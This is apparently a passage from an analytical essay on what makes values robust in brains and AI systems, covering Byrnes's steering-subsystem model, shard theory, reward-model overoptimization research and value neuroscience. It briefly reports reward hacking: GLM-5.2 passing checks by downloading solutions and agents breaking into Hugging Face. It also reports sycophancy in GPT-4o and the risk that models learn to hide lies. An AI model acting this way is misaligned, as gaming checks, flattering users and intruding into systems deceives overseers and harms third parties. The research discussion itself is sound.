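Sutskever attributed the robustness of human values to the simplicity of emotions. In Byrnes's model, a single fast score has no special advantage. Any robustness comes from having many predictors, each trained by its own innate signal, and from a steering subsystem that training barely changes. For example, a person may have learned to enjoy a friend's company, which gives the friend a high valence guess, and still recoil when the friend raises a fist. The predictor of flinching was trained on a different signal, so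 it can be right when the valence guess is wrong. Years of pleasant company also can't change the brainstem so that being hit feels good.

This arrangement should help most when a person's needs change, because hunger or nausea can immediately change the valence of a familiar food. It should help less reliably with unfamiliar inputs. The predictors extend to new cases through ordinary learning, which can go wrong, and innate circuits can correct them only when the circuits detect something relevant.

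Innate circuits are seriously limited as a check on learned values. Byrnes accepts that when the steering subsystem relies fully on the learned guess, all the information guiding the choice of thoughts comes from the learning subsystem. The brainstem has its own evidence about the taste of spoiled milk but almost none about a pension plan, where it depends on how learned predictors respond to the idea of being poor or of disappointing one's family. Many of the modern decisions that impressed Sutskever are more like choosing a pension plan.

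People who suffered ventromedial damage in early childhood have impaired social behavior, a finding that was awkward for Sutskever but that Byrnes's model can explain. In his model, innate circuits can't respond properly to an abstract social situation unless learned predictors translate it, so damage to the cortex could have this effect. But any theory that gives learning a large role in social behavior would lead us to expect much the same.

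### How much of this anatomy is known

Marblestone told Patel that Byrnes's synthesis is "very speculative." In Asterisk, he adds that the theory is incomplete both biologically and algorithmically, and that testing it without a better map of the brain would mean searching without much idea of where to look. Byrnes also presents the model as his own view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

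Some evidence supports parts of this view. A 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone expected this, because a learning system needs only a generic structure and a learning rule, while the innate circuits that train it require many specific instructions. If he is right, the innate side of human motivation is complex, contrary to what Sutskever supposed. However, these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which could account for some of the variety. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified hypothalamic neurons that make isolated mice seek company. This shows that innate circuits can drive social behavior, but not that they train predictors elsewhere in the brain.

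The most relevant evidence comes from songbirds. A young bird memorizes an adult's song and then practices thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether each note comes closer to the memorized song or moves further from it, so the bird's reward signal depends on something it learned. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals and the song stops changing. Fruit flies offer some support for separate teaching signals, since they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that project to different compartments of a learning center. Neither result shows whether human shame or compassion develops as Byrnes proposes.

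### What current reward models lack

If Byrnes is right, a reward model combines two jobs that the brain keeps separate: learning to recognize abstract qualities such as helpfulness, which Thought Assessors do, and determining what counts as good, which the steering subsystem does. When a reward model makes a mistake, no independent circuit overrides it, and giving the model several scores wouldn't add one. Training can't alter the fixed checks that developers now use, but these checks detect only a few crude features of the result, which allowed GLM-5.2's tricks.

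Byrnes also criticizes reward functions that depend only on visible actions and the state of the world, which he calls "behaviorist". Such a function can punish a lie only when the grader notices it, so punishing lies is the same as punishing getting caught. He expects a capable system to learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying, and to learn this early, because people's annoyance follows directly from catching the lie.

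He contrasts this with compassion. In a thought experiment, a supernatural being offers to buy Byrnes's spouse a bubble tea if Byrnes presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he would refuse because believing that the aliens were dying would be painful, which means his reward depends on his thoughts as well as his actions.

Byrnes (2026), in *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment*, links different training signals to different kinds of misbehavior. Training on human approval encourages flattery, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Training on automatic checks encourages a model to pass them by any means, and he cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training on another language model's judgments encourages tricks that fool the judge, especially on tasks too hard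 for the judge to follow. Byrnes says these models aren't his main area of expertise and that he relies on other people's reports about them. His examples fit the scheme, but they don't test it because he chose them to illustrate it.

It is also unclear how far the comparison with brains applies to language models, which learn much of what they know by imitating human text. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus reasons in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions it got from text and from training on AI feedback. The commenter saw no clear reason why learning this way couldn't produce decent social instincts. Byrnes, who had anticipated a version of this argument, thinks such cases are less unfamiliar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. The disagreement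 is partly about whether anyone has yet tested these models on something truly new.

### What Byrnes recommends

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that researchers think too narrowly about what a reward function can be. Byrnes wants some of the reward to depend on an AI system's thoughts, which would require a way to identify concepts inside its network. Rewarding thoughts isn't enough to make a system safe, since a reward for curiosity also depends on the system's internal state, and Byrnes thinks it makes matters worse.

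He also suggests controlling when the parts of the system that feed into reward can learn. In his account of compassion, a predictor learns to recognize the presence of another person, but its learning rate is zero unless innate detectors are picking up a face, a voice or a touch. The predictor still responds when someone thinks of an absent friend, so people care about friends they can't see. Because it isn't learning then, they don't learn from the friend's absence that betrayal is harmless.

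Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, proposes giving AI modified versions of two human drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. He warns that this drive alone could lead a powerful system to strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that someone admires you, and in people it grows into pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes hopes that this pride would restrain Sympathy Reward. He would leave out the corresponding drives to see enemies suffer and to provoke them.

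For now, he prefers a system that takes pride in working out the truth and telling people about it, even when they disagree. He expects this plan to fail, but considers the alternatives worse. He had earlier associated kindness with pausing the updates to a system's desires, but now thinks that pausing by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion. The important feature of the alien example is that the reward depends on the belief that the aliens are happy.

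### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner drew heavily on Byrnes's picture of the brain but reached a different view of what makes values last. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes their theory. When a friend smiles at someone, the smile is rewarding, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, like deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time these thoughts form a "shard," which influences decisions in situations similar to those where it formed. In their theory, a person's values are a collection of these shards.

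*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024) retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who likes juice. The baby first learns to grab a juice pouch within reach, then to move around in search of one, and later to keep track of where one might be. A simple reward for juice produces several behaviors and some knowledge of the world, and the baby never needs the goal of maximizing reward.

Once people can plan, their existing values affect which rewards they experience. A man who loves his family may refuse an addictive drug because he foresees that he would come to care about the drug instead. The drug would be highly rewarding, but he never takes it, so that reward never changes his values. Byrnes accepts this mechanism and says it's why he has never smoked. He adds that some opioid addicts take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids, and so change their own reward to match what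 they value.

An imperfect reward might therefore be good enough for training an AI system if it instills good values early and the system then protects them, as Turner suggested in a 2022 proposal. But a system with bad values would protect those too, and its developers might be unable to correct it. The outcome would depend on which values formed first, which is hard to predict from the reward function.

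*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* objects that the theory resembles conditioning and leaves out "top-down" influences, which may make values less tied to particular contexts. Someone who concludes that eating meat is wrong may lose their appetite for dozens of dishes in a week, without a bad experience with any of them. The juice example doesn't explain how one conclusion could change so many values at once.

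### Can the learner outgrow its teacher?

Innate drives are easy to exploit, as candy and opioids show. Byrnes thinks that learning itself encourages this, because the longer desires adjust to a reward function, the better they fit it, including its errors. But he replies that compassion and pride reward some beliefs about other people, so a person can't satisfy them just by behaving well in public.

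The commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* doubts that innate compassion has so much influence. Before the eighteenth century, almost nobody objected to slavery, even people who saw slaves suffer every day. The commenter credits much of the later change to culture and deliberate reasoning. Byrnes maintains that reasoning must ultimately start from something that just feels good or bad, and that this is as true of a hunger striker's wish for freedom as of the wish for food. Both may be right, since an innate drive could explain why people can care about others without determining whom they care about. Byrnes thinks that people unconsciously decide whether to empathize with someone, partly based on which choice feels better. If so, the innate circuits don't settle who receives empathy, which is one of the most important moral questions.

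A further problem is that a more capable learner might plan to alter its own steering subsystem. Innate circuits would judge that plan like any other thought and approve it if its scorecard looked good enough. People can't easily operate on their own brainstems, but an AI system might edit its own code. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) argues that a system wouldn't deceive itself about what it values, because it would judge a plan to do so by its current values. Someone who loves the moon, for example, wouldn't choose to mistake a paper circle on the ceiling for it. A reader replied that people deceive themselves in this way all the time.

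Byrnes is also unsure whether human-like honesty would survive in a system far more powerful than the people around it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says that when he's tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A system that could lie without risk would have no reason to picture this. He concludes that pride in honesty can survive even then, but only if the system develops it in the right way.

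Byrnes has no solution to the conflict between a fixed teacher and a learner that keeps changing. If the predictors keep learning from innate reactions, new technology will eventually create situations in which those reactions are a bad guide. If the predictors stop learning, they will no longer respond to what they originally learned to detect, because the system's concepts will keep changing. He leans toward letting them learn, mainly because people already live with that risk.

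## The view that a learned score fails when a system optimizes against it

Byrnes worries that a learner may come to exploit the innate circuits that train it. Researchers who study AI reward models have measured a simpler version of this, in which a fixed learned score takes the place of those circuits. They search for answers with higher and higher scores, judge those answers by a better standard, and often find that quality rises and then falls. This pattern, called overoptimization, illustrates Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

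If this view is right, Sutskever and Byrnes both leave out an important way that a learned signal can fail. Even a simple signal, or one that innate circuits correct, can fail if its errors are large enough and a system searches hard enough for them.

### Why the highest score tends to be too high

The easiest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose again that each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the top score tends to exceed the answer's true quality, just as the winning bid in an auction tends to exceed the item's value.

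How much this matters depends on how often very large errors occur. In the table below, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors in the middle column follow the same distribution, and those in the last column follow a heavy-tailed one (Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom). Typical errors are about the same size in both columns. Half of the normal errors are within 0.67 of zero, and half of the heavy-tailed ones are within 0.82. But about one heavy-tailed error in 200 is greater than 10, which almost never happens with normal errors.

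| Answers sampled (n) | Average quality of the winner, normal errors | Average quality of the winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.04 |

With normal errors, half of the top-scoring answer's score is error, but its quality keeps rising as the system searches more answers. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the gain in quality peaks at around a dozen answers and then shrinks toward zero. The top-scoring answer among 10,000 has an average score of about 125, of which quality contributes 0.04.

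For example, an answer that scores 5 might have a quality of 2.5 and an error of 2.5, or a quality of 0 and an error of 5. If errors are normally distributed, the even split is about 500 times as likely, because very large values are so rare in a normal distribution. With the heavy-tailed errors, the answer that is all error is about four times as likely as the even split, and that ratio grows quickly at higher scores.

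People rarely search this hard. Someone choosing a restaurant may compare ten places, and at n = 10 both columns show a clear gain. A gut feeling could be as error-prone as a reward model and still look robust, because people don't use it to choose among 10,000 options. A food company comes closer to that kind of search when it tests thousands of recipes to find the most tempting one.

### Errors that depend on quality

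In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results. If the errors are independent of quality and large ones are rare enough, harder selection raises quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. If the errors have a much heavier tail than quality, the selected answers end up no better than unselected ones. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, although it is no worse than picking an answer at random. If quality has the heavier tail, selection still works because the best answers are good enough to stand out from the errors.

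Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot, and most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts that would fool one of the models and found none with extreme scores. Yet overoptimization still occurs in experiments with reward models, even though their errors seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors are not independent of quality.

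A variation on one of their examples shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the score of any mediocre answer, meaning one within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and large ones are rare. But scores of 6 come far more often from mediocre answers with large positive errors than from excellent answers, so a hard enough search returns almost only mediocre answers.

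When a score's errors depend on the quality of the answers, selecting by that score can also be worse than not selecting at all. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works through a case of the strong form in which the worst answers tend to have the largest errors and the errors have a heavy tail. Optimization then drives quality toward its lowest possible value.

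A reward model can have flaws like these and still pass its tests. Fluri and colleagues proved that low training error does not guarantee good behavior after optimization. For example, suppose a reward model scores answers perfectly, except that one answer in 10,000 is worthless and gets the highest score. A test on 1,000 typical answers has a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. But if a developer samples 50,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a worthless answer will almost certainly be among those tied for the top. Reinforcement learning can do more damage than sampling, because once the language model produces such an answer, training makes it more common.

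### The experiment that measured overoptimization

Measuring a decline in quality takes a great many human judgments, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers.

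They measured the amount of optimization by how far the language model had drifted from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the answers the optimized model gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. If every answer it gives is ten times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.4 nats for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed two curves:

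best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly the curve bends back down. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.25. At d = 5 the gain is zero, and beyond that the selected answers are worse than random ones. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

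Reinforcement learning drifted much further than best-of-n to reach the same gain, and it also drifted further before quality declined. The amount of drift is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality declined less, and β changed smoothly enough with proxy size that the researchers could predict the peak gold score. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked after almost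 the same amount of drift as a smaller model's.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the loss to independent error, shown in the table's middle column. This error makes gains smaller than the proxy predicts, but it can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers that no longer resemble the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data because they contained more information, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher. Optimization then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments.

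The gold model stands in for human raters, which probably makes the results too optimistic. Real raters disagree, get tired and sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. A model trained on their choices can also exploit those errors. Proxies with the same architecture as the gold model may also share some of its blind spots, in which case the gold score would miss some of the decline.

### The same pattern in newer models

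Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers. This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxies, so the exact formula is uncertain. But growth in proportion to the data fitted badly in every test, so developers can't expect to remove the problem just by collecting more of the same labels.

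Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, showed that selection can fail even if all scores follow normal distributions. Suppose correct answers to a problem score 3 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average. At n = 90 that is 3 standard deviations, so the best correct answer and the best wrong answer both score about 6. At n = 8,192 it is 4.2, and the best wrong answer wins by about 8.5 to 7.2. In general, the wrong answers catch up at about

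n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong answers. The formula applies when correct answers have the higher average and wrong ones the wider spread. Yano and colleagues found this combination in about 71% of the cases they examined.

Yano and colleagues tested reward models from near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking on mathematics and programming problems, having them choose from up to 8,192 answers per problem. With one of these, a 1.7-billion-parameter model called Skywork-Reward-V2, average accuracy rose from 32.6% with 32 answers to 37.3% with 8,192. But on the problems where overoptimization occurred, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. They identified these problems by the decline in accuracy, so the size of the fall is not typical. Still, average accuracy can keep improving while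 a reward model gets steadily worse at choosing answers to some problems.

How soon a learned score fails under optimization varies between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, examined the top end of the score distribution for 500 prompts and found that its shape varied widely. With four reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, ordinary best-of-n selection often raised true quality at first, then lowered it as n approached 1,024. A single n for all prompts will therefore be too small for some and too large for others.

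Overoptimization also occurs in training methods that adjust the language model directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also describes these methods well. This suggests that overoptimization results from optimizing heavily against limited preference data and doesn't require a separate reward model.

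### Unfamiliar inputs and inherited biases

New kinds of questions, like optimization, can take a reward model beyond its training data. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, from prompts newly written by people rather than reused from other benchmarks. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other skills, and most require the reward model to pick the one good answer out of four. On average, models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The format probably accounts for some of this drop, since guessing gets 25% right with four answers and 50% with the original's two. The new questions are also harder, so the drop doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone.

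A benchmark score also has to predict what happens when a developer trains against the reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with later performance, but the high-ranking models that Yano and colleagues tested still failed. A benchmark with four answers per question can reveal little about a flaw that appears once in thousands of answers.

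*Rubric Dropout*, a 2026 paper, optimized a system against a reward based on written grading criteria instead of a single overall preference. One test used difficult medical questions from outside the training set. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the gap between them had widened from 29 to 44 points. In science the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The damage was largest on questions unlike those in training, as we would expect from the argument about unfamiliar answers.

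Some biases come from accidents in the preference data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, probably because many of the answers people preferred contained them. A bias toward long answers arises in the same way and is hard to remove. Correcting for length in the direct methods changed how quality varied with drift but didn't prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Flattery, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o, is a more difficult case because many people prefer the flattering answer when they compare two. A reward model that learns this preference predicts their choices correctly. The error is in the choices themselves, so testing the model against more choices of the same kind wouldn't detect it.

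Other biases come from the language model that a reward model is built on, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined reward models by having them score every token in their vocabulary as a reply to a prompt. Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models favored different values, and the researchers traced these differences to the original language models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same source and amount of preference data. Two developers could therefore train on identical human judgments and end up with different scores. Averaging several reward models wouldn't remove a bias they all inherited from the same base.

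### Limits on drift

Developers know that reward models make mistakes, and most limit how far they optimize against these models. The standard safeguard is the drift penalty that OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

Kwa and colleagues showed that a penalty based on KL divergence can fail if errors have heavy tails. With the heavy-tailed errors in the table, a model could behave like the reference model 99.9% of the time and give answers that score above 1,000 the rest of the time. Its average score would rise by about 2, with a divergence of only 0.007 nats. With normal errors, the same rise would take a divergence of 1 nat, and half of the rise would reflect real quality. A KL penalty depends on how far the model's overall behavior has moved, so rare answers add little to it even when their scores are extremely high.

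This may be a minor concern for current reward models, since their scores seem to have light tails. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty in the 2022 experiment worked like ending training early. It stopped the drift sooner but gave no higher gold score for the same amount of drift. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

In tests by Hsu and colleagues, a stricter penalty, which punishes large changes in probability more heavily, prevented the decline, but quality leveled off early and the extra samples didn't improve it. Their method estimates how the scores are distributed for each prompt and adjusts the penalty accordingly. It reached higher quality than the strict penalty without the later decline, although the estimate is unreliable with fewer than about 50 samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*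 (2026) also found that a different penalty kept scores and quality moving together more closely than the KL penalty did when rewards had heavy tails.

A more direct approach is to rely less on the reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers those scores before choosing the best answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, ordinary selection improved and then got worse as the number of samples grew, while the cautious version kept improving. These problems are a favorable case because a correct solution rarely needs to look strange. On a task where the best answer is original, the same penalty would lower that answer's score.

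### Stopping at the peak

If quality rises before it falls, a developer can stop optimizing near the peak. Research by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the allowed drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller limit leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Yano and colleagues tried to find the peak for each problem without knowing which answers were correct. Their method sorts the scores into a high group, which it treats as correct answers, and a low group, which it treats as wrong ones. It stops when the formula for n* predicts that more samples would make choosing a wrong answer more likely. For the Skywork model, the method needed 28% fewer samples at the largest budget. Accuracy on the problems prone to overoptimization still fell by half, from 15.8% to 7.9%, but without the method it fell to 3.7%.

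Stopping early also assumes that quality has a single peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways quality can change as optimization gets stronger. It may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the beginning, or fall first and rise later. Developers could easily find the right stopping point if they could measure true quality throughout, but they train reward models because frequent measurement is impractical, so they can check only occasionally.

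Those checks can miss the problem too. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained with a vision-based reward model. The robots succeeded at their tasks more often as training went on, so an ordinary check would have shown only progress. But one kind of failure also became more common, which the researchers could detect only by looking for it separately in the simulator's record of events.

### Fresh judgments and mechanical checks

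A developer can also keep retraining the reward model on people's judgments of the language model's latest answers. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the total drift d is split into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

βd ln k

Two rounds add 0.69βd, four add 1.39βd and eight add 2.08βd. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each new round takes as much work as the last but helps less. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization, but by less each time.

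Fresh human judgments are probably the best remedy for an outdated reward model, because they correct the errors the language model is currently exploiting. They also bring the scheme closer to Byrnes's picture of a teacher that never stops correcting. They can't fix errors that people make when judging, such as preferring flattery, and they are least useful on tasks too hard for people to judge.

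Mechanical checks avoid the learned score. A program either passes its tests or fails them, however unusual its code looks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a guarantee about how well a trained model will do on new kinds of prompts. The guarantee applies when the same kind of check works on the new prompts, as when unit tests run on new programs or a symbolic verifier checks new mathematics problems. In these cases an unfamiliar question doesn't make the reward less accurate, which is an advantage over any reward model.

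But the guarantee concerns how often answers pass the check. GLM-5.2 passed its checks by downloading finished solutions, and such a bound would count those as successes. Developers also still depend on learned scores to judge things like good advice or a clear explanation.

### Does greater capability make the problem worse?

The strongest version of this view concerns systems far more capable than today's. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, because people can't write down everything they care about, and they prove this under certain conditions. Simple or random behavior is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still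 produces something valuable, much as stopping optimization at the peak does.

Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that current methods of AI development produce. The results describe a real system only if their conditions hold for it and its objective stays fixed. But developers replace reward models when they notice a problem. Marklund and colleagues accept that this usually works today, and that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless.

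The experiments so far don't show that more capable models overoptimize more. Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores in language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. But they tested only those two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate its reward. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

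## The view that the brain keeps no single measure of value

Sutskever and Byrnes disagree about what keeps human values on track, but both assume that the brain rates options on a single scale from bad to good. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue that it usually doesn't. They accept that people can work out a value when they need one, but think people make most choices by comparing options directly or following learned tendencies, without storing a number for each option. If they are right, a reward model's score is more like the formulas economists use to describe choices than like anything in the brain. But other neuroscientists have recorded neurons whose firing looks very much like such a score.

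Hayden and Niv use "value" to mean the worth of one item, such as an apple or an hour of free time, on a scale that covers everything a person might choose. Value in this sense is closer to the size of a single reward than to a value function's forecast, and it must stay the same regardless of the other options. The common-currency hypothesis in neuroscience is that the brain calculates and compares such values.

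### Choosing without a number

Economists usually don't claim these values exist in anyone's head. Milton Friedman compared a person making choices to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had calculated the angles but may know little geometry. Hayden and Niv think neuroscientists took this description of behavior and assumed the brain implements it.

Some choices clearly don't require it. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car may take the orange, and someone who needs to get across town will take the car, without pricing either. For closer choices, people can use simple rules. One is to compare options on a single attribute and move on to another only if the first doesn't settle the matter. Another is to pick whichever option wins on more attributes. Suppose someone ranks three apartments like this:

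| Apartment | Rent | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| C | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Apartment B beats apartment A on size and location, C beats B on rent and location, and A beats C on rent and size. As with raters whose preferences go in circles, no set of values could produce all three results. In experiments where people uncover information piece by piece, they tend to look at one attribute across all the options before turning to the next. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that people don't add up a value for each option. But someone could read the information in that order and still keep a running total for each option.

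An old gambling puzzle raises a different problem. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three and so on. Each possibility adds 50 cents to the average payout (½ × $1, ¼ × $2, ⅛ × $4), so the average is infinite, yet people won't pay even $10 to play. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. Hayden and Niv argue that this explains people's choices only if the value of money levels off so quickly that the same curve fails in other settings. Simple rules that don't maximize value fit the choices better.

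Honeybees show how a group can choose well when none of its members knows what each option is worth. A swarm looking for a new home sends scouts to potential sites, which differ in about 20 ways that matter. Each scout checks three or four of these, not very accurately, and returns to recruit other bees if the site seems good enough. The sites then compete for followers. A site's follower count tends to rise with its quality, but it also depends on which other sites are competing. It therefore isn't a value in Hayden and Niv's sense, though an observer might mistake it for the swarm's estimate of value. Hayden and Niv suspect that many recordings from the brain are like this count.

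### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv propose that brains often learn a policy, a set of tendencies to act, without learning the value of each action. Their main example is an actor-critic method, the family that includes PPO. The critic predicts the reward from the current situation as a whole, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than predicted.

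Suppose four levers give a monkey 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may learn to always press the third lever, with final tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This is an excellent policy, but these tendencies don't show that the second lever is better than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third. The critic's forecast of 3 drops applies to the whole situation, so it doesn't contain this information either.

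Two experiments suggest that people learn in a similar way. In 2011 Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw showed participants the results of both the option they chose and the one they rejected. Participants' choices and brain signals suggested that they adjusted the two options in opposite directions, as if learning how strongly to prefer one to the other. Someone tracking values would update each option's value according to its own result.

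In 2015 Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. Suppose, for illustration, that the first pair pays €0.75 and €0.25 on average and the second costs €0.25 and €0.75. When people then chose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to choose the losing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair, even though it was worth €0.50 less in this example.

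Hayden and Niv conclude that value learning can't explain this mistake. However, a learner that stored each option's value relative to the average of its pair would make the same mistake, because the winning option would be stored as −0.25 and the losing one as +0.25. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a single scale for everything than against stored values in general.

### The case for a common currency

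*The root of all value* (Levy and Glimcher, 2012) proposed that a few brain areas represent different rewards on a common scale. The main one is in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that EVR's surgery damaged. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* reviews a study that found that activity in a single part of this region tracked how much people would pay for money, trinkets and snacks. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes another in which activity in the region tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces.

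Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 brain-imaging studies with 3,857 participants. Of the 200 studies that found activity rising with value anywhere in the brain, 112 found it in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, while only 12 of the 77 that found activity falling as value rose found it there. The region responded both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome, and to both money and rewards like food. The anterior insula, by contrast, tended to respond more to both larger rewards and larger penalties, which suggests it tracks how important an outcome is. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result about the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in *Economic value in the Brain*, which combined 24 studies of what people would pay in an auction.

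These findings make it unlikely that this region's link to value is a coincidence. But one point in a brain scan averages the activity of many neurons, so money and snacks could activate different neurons in the same place. The overlap is also incomplete. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* found some regions that tracked moral value more strongly than financial value, and others that tracked financial value more strongly.

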